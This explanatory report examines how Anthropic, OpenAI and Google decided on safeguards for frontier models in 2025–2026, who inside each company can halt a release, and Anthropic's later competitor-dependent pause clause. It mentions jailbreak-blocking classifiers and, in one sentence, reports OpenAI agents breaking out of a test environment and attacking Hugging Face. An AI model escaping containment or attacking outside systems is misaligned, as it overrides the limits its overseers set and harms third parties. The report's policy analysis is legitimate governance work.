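1. Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the threshold, and must show that its ASL-3 safeguards are adequate.
2. If it can't, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy) may approve interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network.
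3. If no interim measure is good enough, Anthropic withdraws the model and offers a weaker one instead. If the weak point is security, it deletes the weights.
4. Until ASL-3 security is in place, Anthropic pauses the training of any model that matches or exceeds the one in question.

Poor protection against misuse could therefore stop a release, but only poor security could stop training. Anthropic expected to need the third step rarely.

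The launch of Claude Opus 4 tested only the first step of Anthropic's policy, though Perrigo called it the policy's "first real test" in the TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. After releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to give its next frontier model ASL-3 protections whether or not it proved to need them, so nobody had to choose between a launch and a halt when the test results for Opus 4 arrived. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted to have the protections ready before they became compulsory and to start improving them early.

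### What ASL-3 required

ASL-3 had one standard for deployment and another for security. To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. Among other things, its testers had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The security standard required protection against theft of the model's weights by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most other attackers. It did not cover employees who can get access to the systems that handle the weights, or states that specifically target the company.

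Anthropic's main defence against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what users type and what Claude writes and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic worried chiefly about universal jailbreaks, ways of writing prompts that reliably defeat a model's protections. An attacker would need a jailbreak that keeps working, because making a weapon takes many questions over a long time. Slower monitoring systems looked for jailbreaks that the classifiers had missed, and Anthropic paid outside researchers to report them. These researchers and other testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic identified fixes.

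Anthropic listed more than 100 new security controls. Employees needed a second person's approval each time they wanted access to the model weights. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. The weights are a very large file, so a low limit gives the company time to notice a theft. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security, within the 5 to 10 percent that the policy had anticipated.

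### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the trial that provided the most direct evidence. Groups of eight to ten people, hired through two contractors, had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

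The control group scored 25 percent on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The uplift from Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic nevertheless judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. The groups were small, and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been about 2.9, which is over the limit. The policy also required a model to be "sufficiently" below the threshold, so a result just under the limit wasn't enough.

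The control group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans from everyone who used the model would have given an uplift of only 4, below the upper mark of 5. Anthropic offered a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative mark, but if that means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, it was also impossible to reach. On that reading, a low score could have reassured the company, but no score could have counted as proof of danger, so a developer that insisted on such proof could have released the model whatever the participants scored.

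Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Mark set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First virology task | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
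| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Designing virus DNA that evades suppliers' screening | Success with at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |

Some of these tests were not very informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts on the questions with images, so that test could no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. On the knowledge questions, both new models did slightly worse than their predecessor, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. The results on the virology tasks, which required a model to work through the many steps of acquiring a pathogen, were more worrying. Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one of them. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model for three days. They noted that it substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also that it made errors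 that would have caused many attackers to fail.

Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, stayed under ASL-2. On both virology tasks it scored in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation, so those tasks alone did not rule out the ability. Anthropic based its decision on the evidence as a whole. Sonnet 4 gave participants much less help in the planning trial, although they used an early version that was probably weaker than the final one, and Deloitte found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic therefore used considerable judgment in applying the rule-out standard.

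One internal team wrote up the results and a second team criticised the write-up. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision together, and Anthropic shared the findings with its board. Anthropic called the measure provisional and, in its announcement *Activating ASL3 protections*, reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

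### OpenAI's "High" classification

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, on 17 July 2025. It treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, which it defined as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company did "not have definitive evidence" of this ability and calls the classification precautionary. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said it would have been "deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations", according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025).

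OpenAI based its decision on the cumulative improvement in its models. Its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and the new one was a little better. If a company compares each model only with the one before, every step may look too small to matter, and its models can cross a threshold without setting off the trigger.

The model's scores on OpenAI's own tests would not have settled the question. It corrected faulty laboratory protocols better than the company's other models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42 percent. On obscure practical knowledge, it scored below the experts' consensus score of 80 percent but above the 80th percentile of individual experts, which was 63 percent. It was no better than earlier models at solving problems in virology experiments, a test on which all of them, including the much older GPT-4o, had beaten the average human.

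Outside experts found more to worry about. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the model ten very hard biology questions. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that depended on extensive searching and that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap probably exaggerates the general improvement. Its virologists also reported that the model could handle background research, experimental design and practical help in a single request, which gave an attacker a clearer path. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could help graduate students considerably, but that a less experienced person would still need laboratory skills and judgment. Some of its mistakes could have set even a semi-experienced user back by months.

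OpenAI had no trial comparing novices with and without the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. OpenAI acted on specific signs of danger, which fits the credible indications standard. We can't tell from its wording how likely it thought the danger was, because a company can lack "definitive evidence" whether it puts the chance at 5 percent or 80 percent.

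The classification required OpenAI to add safeguards before the launch. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommended the High level and found the safeguards sufficient. One automated system flagged every conversation about biology, and a second, more capable one checked whether an answer was too dangerous to show. OpenAI also scanned conversations to find and ban users trying to make a weapon. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the launch, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security controls that its High level requires.

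In its assessment *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, commended OpenAI for classifying the model without definitive evidence and recommended the practice to other developers. OpenAI used almost the same sentence in the system card for its next major model, GPT-5.

### Google's early-warning alert

Google's framework has "critical capability levels", which correspond to other companies' thresholds, and sets an alert below each of them. In cybersecurity, one level covers models that could help attackers enough to cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. In spring 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the model card, in which Google said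 a revised model might reach that level within months and that it had therefore "accelerated" its mitigation efforts.

An alert of this kind works as a safety margin because it gives the developer time to build safeguards. For example, a company might consider a model dangerous at 80 points on some test. Its models improve by up to 5 points a month, it tests them every three months, and it needs four months to build the safeguards. A model just below the alert level at one test may be 15 points above it by the next, and its successors may gain 20 more while the company builds the safeguards. The alert must therefore be set at least 35 points below the danger level, at 45. If the test may also understate a model's ability by 10 points, the alert must be set at 35.

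With a wide margin, many harmless models will set off the alert. That is tolerable when an alert only starts preparations, but much less so when it stops a release. The margin also works only if progress is fairly steady. If a new training method adds 40 points between two tests, the model will already be dangerous when the company finds out. An alert is also useful only if the developer acts on it, and outsiders had to take it largely on trust that Google did. Newman and colleagues argue for generous margins, but they don't want the companies to set them alone.

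Anthropic had a similar checkpoint for the danger that AI might take over AI research. It tested whether models could do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, an ability well short of the actual threshold. Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security more or less in place by the time models could do these tasks. Opus 4 passed one of the checkpoint's two tests and failed the other.

### What a later laboratory trial changes

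Three weeks after the launch of Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether tests like Anthropic's show that a model could help an amateur develop a bioweapon. Written plans and quiz answers leave out the laboratory work, where many attempts would fail. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial that measured this work directly. They had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the series, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

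This trial is better evidence than anything the companies had in 2025, and it should lower estimates of how much those models could help a beginner. Anthropic had acknowledged in the system card that text-based trials were "substantially weaker proxies" for the real world. But the trial doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake.

The percentages correspond to only four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the comparison is very imprecise. By a standard calculation, these results are compatible with AI having cut the success rate by more than three-quarters or having nearly tripled it. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. It also measured the effect on ordinary participants, while the experts who tested ChatGPT agent were most concerned about resourceful, persistent novices. There may be few such people, and a trial of this size could easily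 include none.

A precaution can be right even if the danger turns out not to exist. A developer that adds safeguards whenever the chance of danger reaches 10 percent will, if its estimates are accurate, add them unnecessarily in up to nine cases out of ten. To show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong, a critic would have to argue that they should have estimated a much lower chance from the evidence they had in the spring and summer of 2025, or that the safeguards were too burdensome to be justified by such a chance.

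The protections also became more important with later models. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, and applied the same ASL-3 protections it had used for the previous model. By then the company had been running and repairing its classifiers for over a year. If it had waited for the results of the laboratory trial, it would have started this work nine months later, when its models were more capable.

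### Why a filter is easier to justify than a halt

The second argument, about cost, is hard to make against a filter because most users never ask about pathogens, and Anthropic expected its classifiers to need only moderate extra computing power. The burden fell mainly on legitimate biologists. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about a third of what OpenAI's second monitoring system flagged was acceptable, and the system missed 16 percent of the dangerous material. Both companies planned to exempt vetted researchers from some restrictions.

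Critics argue that this light burden also makes the 2025 decisions a poor precedent for a pause. Developers can easily act on weak evidence when the action burdens them little. Suppose again that a missed danger is nine times as bad as an unnecessary halt, so that a halt is justified once the chance of danger reaches 10 percent. If a filter is a hundredth as burdensome as the halt and would prevent four-fifths of the harm, adding it is justified at a chance of about 0.14 percent. Between those two figures, a company should add the filter and keep going. A developer that adds filters at a 2 percent chance of danger is behaving sensibly, but its decision is not evidence that it would halt at 20 percent.

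The objection is valid but incomplete, because the burden was small partly as a result of the commitment. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 on launch day because it had spent months building the classifiers and security controls that its policy specified. Without them, it would have had to adopt interim measures or withdraw the model when it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Filters also can't stop thieves who copy the weights from running the model themselves, so that danger requires either adequate security or a halt.

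The incentives change when no safeguard is ready. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also had to rule out a higher threshold, which concerned substantial help to a state's weapons programme. Its policy assigned ASL-4 protections to that threshold but had not yet specified them, so failing to rule it out would have been far more disruptive. The company concluded with confidence that the model was well below the threshold. An outside expert who tested the model for two days found it about as capable as its predecessor. However, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were clearly below the rule-out mark on only four of six computational biology tasks. Anthropic attributed some of the high scores to answers that the models had found in the literature or remembered from training. That explanation may well be right, but a company has more reason to accept such an explanation when the alternative is a halt.

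## Who can stop a model inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer accepted the company's explanation of those scores, and the same two people would have had to order the halt. OpenAI and Anthropic have both created bodies meant to check the chief executive, but the powers of these bodies differ greatly.

### How a decision travels at OpenAI

OpenAI first set out its chain of decisions in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. Staff tested a model and passed the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which the framework created. The group sent its reports to the leadership and the board at the same time, so the directors didn't have to rely on the chief executive for the results. The leadership then decided, but the board "holds the right to reverse decisions" (quoted in ETV Bharat). The advisory group could not itself stop a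 model. The chief executive appointed its members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

A right to reverse is weaker than a right to approve, because the launch goes ahead if the directors are slow, divided or unaware of it. OpenAI (2025) told the Paris AI summit that its board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to oversee major releases. Altman left the committee that year, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee "provides oversight". The framework alone does not indicate that the committee has a veto.

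### What the attorneys general secured

The OpenAI safety committee's veto comes from a legal agreement. In October 2025 OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the safety committee within the nonprofit and gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Delaware's conditions, reproduced in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, give the committee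 the same power.

The committee can therefore stop a release on weaker evidence than management would need under the framework. No published standard sets how much evidence is enough, so management can't know in advance what will satisfy the committee. On safety and security, the agreement requires the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, and not the financial interests of stockholders. In the formula for when a pause is worthwhile, C would then include the benefits that users receive late but not the revenue that investors lose.

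It is less clear whether the committee can halt training. The clause on halting mentions only releases, but the approval right may also cover training, since the committee oversees safety in development and deployment. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the right. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring at two advocacy groups, points out that outsiders don't know which decisions OpenAI counts as "safety and security".

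The nonprofit's board could also narrow the committee's authority. It must notify California's attorney general beforehand but doesn't need his consent. Abolishing the power to halt releases would presumably breach the agreement, and California could then sue in a San Francisco court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would "file a lawsuit if I have to". If OpenAI's structure held down its share price, a legal scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked to renegotiate.

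### How a decision travels at Anthropic

Anthropic still leaves the decision with the same two executives, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). If a release needs approval from both, either can stop it.

The officer is not independent of the business. Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024. Both are co-founders, and each had more than 240 million Anthropic shares at the end of September 2026, according to prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. A chief executive would also find it harder to push out a co-founder than an ordinary head of safety.

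The board is above the two executives and can normally overrule a chief executive. The members of its safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In Sharma's account of the prospectus, this committee "helps oversee" safety. That is a much weaker power than the approval right its counterpart at OpenAI has.

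Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but that legal form does not make its directors answer to the public, so it created the Trust, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. The Trust advises the board and the leadership, and it holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to the account of the prospectus in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

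The Trust has a vote on a particular plan only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report that makes this case, so the Trust can stop the plan by withholding its approval. If Anthropic argues instead that its own safeguards are good enough, the trustees have no vote, even if they think the argument is wrong. Sharma asks who ensures that Anthropic obtains the approvals before it proceeds.

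To stop any other release, the Trust would have to work through the board, where its majority is less secure than it seems. The Trust elects three of the seven directors, the other shareholders elect three, and the Trust nominates the seventh. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that appointing or removing the seventh director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. The trustees might need weeks to replace directors and persuade a majority to overrule the chief executive, when the launch could be days away.

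### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 in the largest public offering on record, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in an online discussion that directors appointed by the Trust had already become a majority on 14 April, before the listing.

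The listing did change who can overrule the Trust. In June, Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. Under the new structure, a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many shares the public buys. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the listing moved this power from investors towards insiders. Shareholders who object to an expensive pause can do little to stop it while the founders support it, but the structure protects a pause much less if the founders want to launch a model and the trustees do not.

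Few outsiders could sue to make Anthropic follow the trust agreement. According to Sharma, an investor or group must have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At the valuation on the first day of trading, the stake would probably cost more than $100 billion. The trustees, Anthropic itself and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, so if management ignored the Trust, the trustees would probably have to sue.

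Sharma also recommends that finance chiefs work out the effect of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash at Anthropic, enough to survive such a delay to one model, and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A company that has promised to spend so much needs its revenue to keep growing, which makes a long pause harder to order.

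| Who | Power over a single release | Who could overrule or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises only | The leadership |
| OpenAI's leadership | Decides, so can stop a release | The safety committee can halt a launch; under the 2023 framework the board could also end a halt |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Power to stop | The nonprofit's board, after notifying California |
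| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide together, so each can probably stop a release | The board |
| Anthropic's board | Power to stop and power to block a stop, through its authority over the chief executive | The Trust, by replacing directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Power to stop if the case for release relies heavily on rivals' risk; otherwise advises | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |

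### Whether anyone has overruled management

OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions the committee held up a model by asking for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that Kolter reported no pushback.

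Kolter's quoted testimony is the best public evidence that one of these bodies uses its power. It does not show that the committee has overruled management, because management apparently agreed to wait. It also leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and on what evidence. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but a company can drop a launch without anyone overruling its executives. There is no public report of Anthropic's board or Trust stopping a release that management wanted.

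A veto can work without anyone using it openly, since executives may not propose a launch they expect the committee to refuse. But a veto may also go unused because executives have learned to propose only what the committee will accept and the committee has learned to ask for little. Outsiders can't tell these situations apart until a committee insists on a halt that management opposes.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

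A veto can also fail because nobody asks the people who hold it. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before either company released them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft tested a version of Bing with the then-unreleased GPT-4 in India in late 2022, without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman disputed this when the newspaper published it, saying the test had not used GPT-4.

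The journalist Keach Hagey gives a similar account in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. She reports that OpenAI's own directors learned of the missing approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. According to Hagey, Altman also told the directors that the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents, she found approval for only one. If these accounts are right, the joint board's formal power made no difference in India. A company could guard against this by making release technically impossible until the reviewers have signed off.

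### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their legal position was very strong because the nonprofit's board controlled the company, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor could vote the directors out.

Within days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. The crisis also threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and from which many employees stood to make money. On 21 November the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, and all but one of those who had dismissed him left the board. Less than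 a month later, OpenAI gave its board the right to reverse safety decisions. TechFinitive's *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework means board can veto CEO Sam Altman* called the timing interesting.

One reading is that the board had no real power. The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. If they had held out, much of the staff might have continued the same research at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. The r in the earlier formula, the fraction of the danger that a halt removes, would then have been close to zero. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* takes the episode as a warning that the real distribution of power in an AI company may not match its documents.

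The other reading is that the directors had real power but used it badly. They gave the staff almost no explanation and had not secured the support they needed from senior managers. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. If so, the November 2023 firing was not an attempt to stop a dangerous model. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale reached these findings.

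The second reading explains more of what happened, but it gives little reason to think Anthropic's Trust could stop a model. Staff may well accept a month's delay to one model if the directors can show them a worrying test result, which is consistent with Kolter's testimony. They are much less likely to accept the loss of a popular chief executive. OpenAI's safety committee can ask for the delay, whereas Anthropic's Trust usually has to change the directors, who may then have to threaten the chief executive's job. The founders and employees whom Mowshowitz describes as able to overrule the Trust resemble the coalition that defeated OpenAI's board, but they would also have the votes to overrule the Trust formally.

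### What independence requires

A body that is supposed to refuse a launch needs members whom management did not choose. OpenAI's advisory group did not meet this requirement in 2023 because the chief executive appointed it. The safety committee is more independent of management because the nonprofit appoints it and its chair may not sit on the company's board. But in September 2026 Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on that board. OpenAI had promised a second such director by late October, one year after the restructuring, but had not yet named anyone. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees elect their own successors, which gives management less influence over who serves.

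Information is harder to secure. Kolter may attend all of the company's board meetings, and he receives whatever the board regularly receives, plus anything else it is told about safety. This doesn't help him if management doesn't tell the board about a problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, after earlier signs of trouble. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about those signs.

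The members also need staff, because part-time directors can't check hundreds of pages of test results alone. Under the California agreement, OpenAI must provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had assigned anyone to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety".

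Finally, a reviewer must be able to refuse without losing their job or authority. The chief executive can remove a member of the advisory group by not renewing their one-year term. Kolter is better protected from management, but the nonprofit's other directors, including Altman, can change the committee's authority. The contract behind the committee's approval right offers even less protection, because OpenAI has to send any amendment to the attorney general promptly but not in advance.

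### How clinical trials do it

Medical researchers have long used independent committees to decide when an experiment has become too dangerous. These data monitoring committees are small groups of doctors and statisticians who examine a trial's results as they accumulate. The sponsor, which pays for the trial, normally doesn't see which treatment is doing better. A separate statistician often prepares the figures, so the committee doesn't have to rely on what the sponsor chooses to pass on.

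Researchers usually fix stopping boundaries before a clinical trial begins. A boundary specifies how strong the evidence must be at each interim look for the committee to consider stopping. It has to be stricter than an ordinary statistical test because each additional look raises the chance of a false alarm. If a treatment has no effect and the committee tests the accumulating data five times, with a 5 percent chance of error each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. A developer that tests a model every few weeks also becomes more likely to get a false alarm as the tests add up.

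The Women's Health Initiative, an American study, tested hormone therapy on 16,608 postmenopausal women. Its stopping boundaries allowed a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly finding a benefit but a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding that the treatment caused breast cancer, so the committee needed less evidence to stop for harm. In May 2002 the breast cancer results crossed their boundary, and an index of the main risks and benefits also pointed to overall harm. The committee recommended stopping, and the government institute that sponsored the trial ended this part of the trial after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5.

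The committee only advised, as monitoring committees generally do, so the sponsor could have rejected its advice. But that would have been hard to defend, because the researchers had written the rule years earlier and independent experts had found that the results met it. Such a committee has less formal power than OpenAI's safety committee but may be harder to ignore. Its members can also use some judgment and recommend stopping before a boundary is crossed or continuing after it.

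AI developers can copy a medical trial's separate flow of information and its rule written in advance more easily than its statistics. Medical researchers count the same events in two comparable groups over several years. A new AI model may differ from the last one in ways that the old tests don't measure, and nobody can count the attacks it might make possible. Still, the thresholds Anthropic set for its 2025 weapons-planning trial worked somewhat like stopping boundaries. But Anthropic also interpreted the result and decided what to do about it. In a medical trial, people with nothing to gain from the launch would have interpreted the result.

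## Anthropic's 2026 decision to make its pause depend on competitors

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to halt mainly by judging whether the company's safeguards were good enough for the model. Since then, they have also had to consider how far behind its competitors are. If a rival is close, Anthropic may have no duty to delay, even if it can't show that its model is safe.

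### The promise before and after February 2026

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under that commitment, Claude Opus 4 would have faced steps ranging from interim measures to a pause in training if it had lacked ASL-3 safeguards.

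Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the company's earlier pause commitment with two narrower promises to delay. One applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". This promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

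The matching clause applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic then promises to do at least as well as those competitors, and to delay until it does. Both clauses stop applying if even one competitor near the frontier is careless.

Under the lead clause, Anthropic must make the case for safety, which is close to the rule-out standard. The burden of proof is reversed for its lead, where Anthropic needs clear evidence that its rivals are behind to justify a pause, so doubt counts against one. It also needs less evidence to end a delay than to begin one, since it only has to stop believing that it is ahead.

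| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Lead clause, versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model that may have reached a danger threshold, without adequate safeguards | A "highly capable" model, a clear lead, and no strong argument that the risk is contained |
| If the danger is uncertain | Anthropic assumes that the model has reached the threshold | Anthropic delays, provided it has the lead |
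| If the rivals' progress is uncertain | Makes no difference | No duty to delay |
| Who judges | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people |
| What ends the halt | Adequate safeguards | A strong argument for safety, or the loss of the lead |

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which clause applies and will have to use its best judgment. No outside body checks its estimate of the lead, but there is one internal check. If Anthropic resumed work mainly because a rival had caught up, its case would probably rely heavily on the risk that rivals already pose, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would then have to approve the Risk Report.

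The definition of "highly capable" narrows both clauses further. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress had doubled, plausibly because of automation. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon but could not transform AI research falls outside the definition. Anthropic says it will keep its ASL-3 protections for such a model, but the policy no longer requires a halt if those protections prove inadequate.

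Anthropic may still pause when neither clause applies. Readers of version 3.0 had found this unclear, and Anthropic (2026) stated it explicitly in version 3.1 in April. The later text adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in other cases. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used this freedom in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. But Anthropic would not break its commitment if it strongly considered a pause and decided against it.

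### How a competitor can block a pause

The lead clause unintentionally lets a competitor block a pause by training a strong model, even if the competitor doesn't know that Anthropic is considering a pause. Even an exaggerated announcement that such a model is nearly finished might be enough, because Anthropic would no longer have clear evidence that its rivals are behind.

Suppose that in half of all cases Anthropic cannot make a strong argument that a highly capable model is safe, and that in half of all cases it has a clear lead. A policy that considered only safety would require a pause half the time. Under the lead clause, the frequency of required pauses depends on how often the two conditions coincide.

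| Relation between the conditions | Chance of a clear lead when the safety argument fails | Chance that the clause requires a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Always occur together | 100% | 50% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 80% | 40% |
| Independent | 50% | 25% |
| Correlation of −0.6 | 20% | 10% |
| Never occur together | 0% | 0% |

A large lead and evidence of danger could tend to occur together or apart. A model far ahead of all others may have abilities that nobody has learned to guard against. But evidence of danger takes time to collect, and rivals catch up in the meantime. If Anthropic is six months ahead and needs two months to test a model, the clause can require a delay for only the remaining four months. If the safety work takes five months, the duty to delay ends before the work is done, because rivals have caught up during the pause.

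Each additional competitor makes a required pause less likely. If Anthropic has four competitors and each independently has an 84 percent chance of being well behind, Anthropic leads all four about half the time. A fifth competitor with the same odds lowers that to 42 percent, even if the other four are no more careless or capable than before.

A pause that rivals ignore may achieve little, so lowering the chance of pausing is not in itself a fault. But under the earlier formula for such pauses, even a small r justifies stopping if danger is likely enough. The lead clause removes the duty to pause entirely once the lead is gone, as if r were zero, even for dangers that a lone pause could largely remove, such as the model escaping Anthropic's control.

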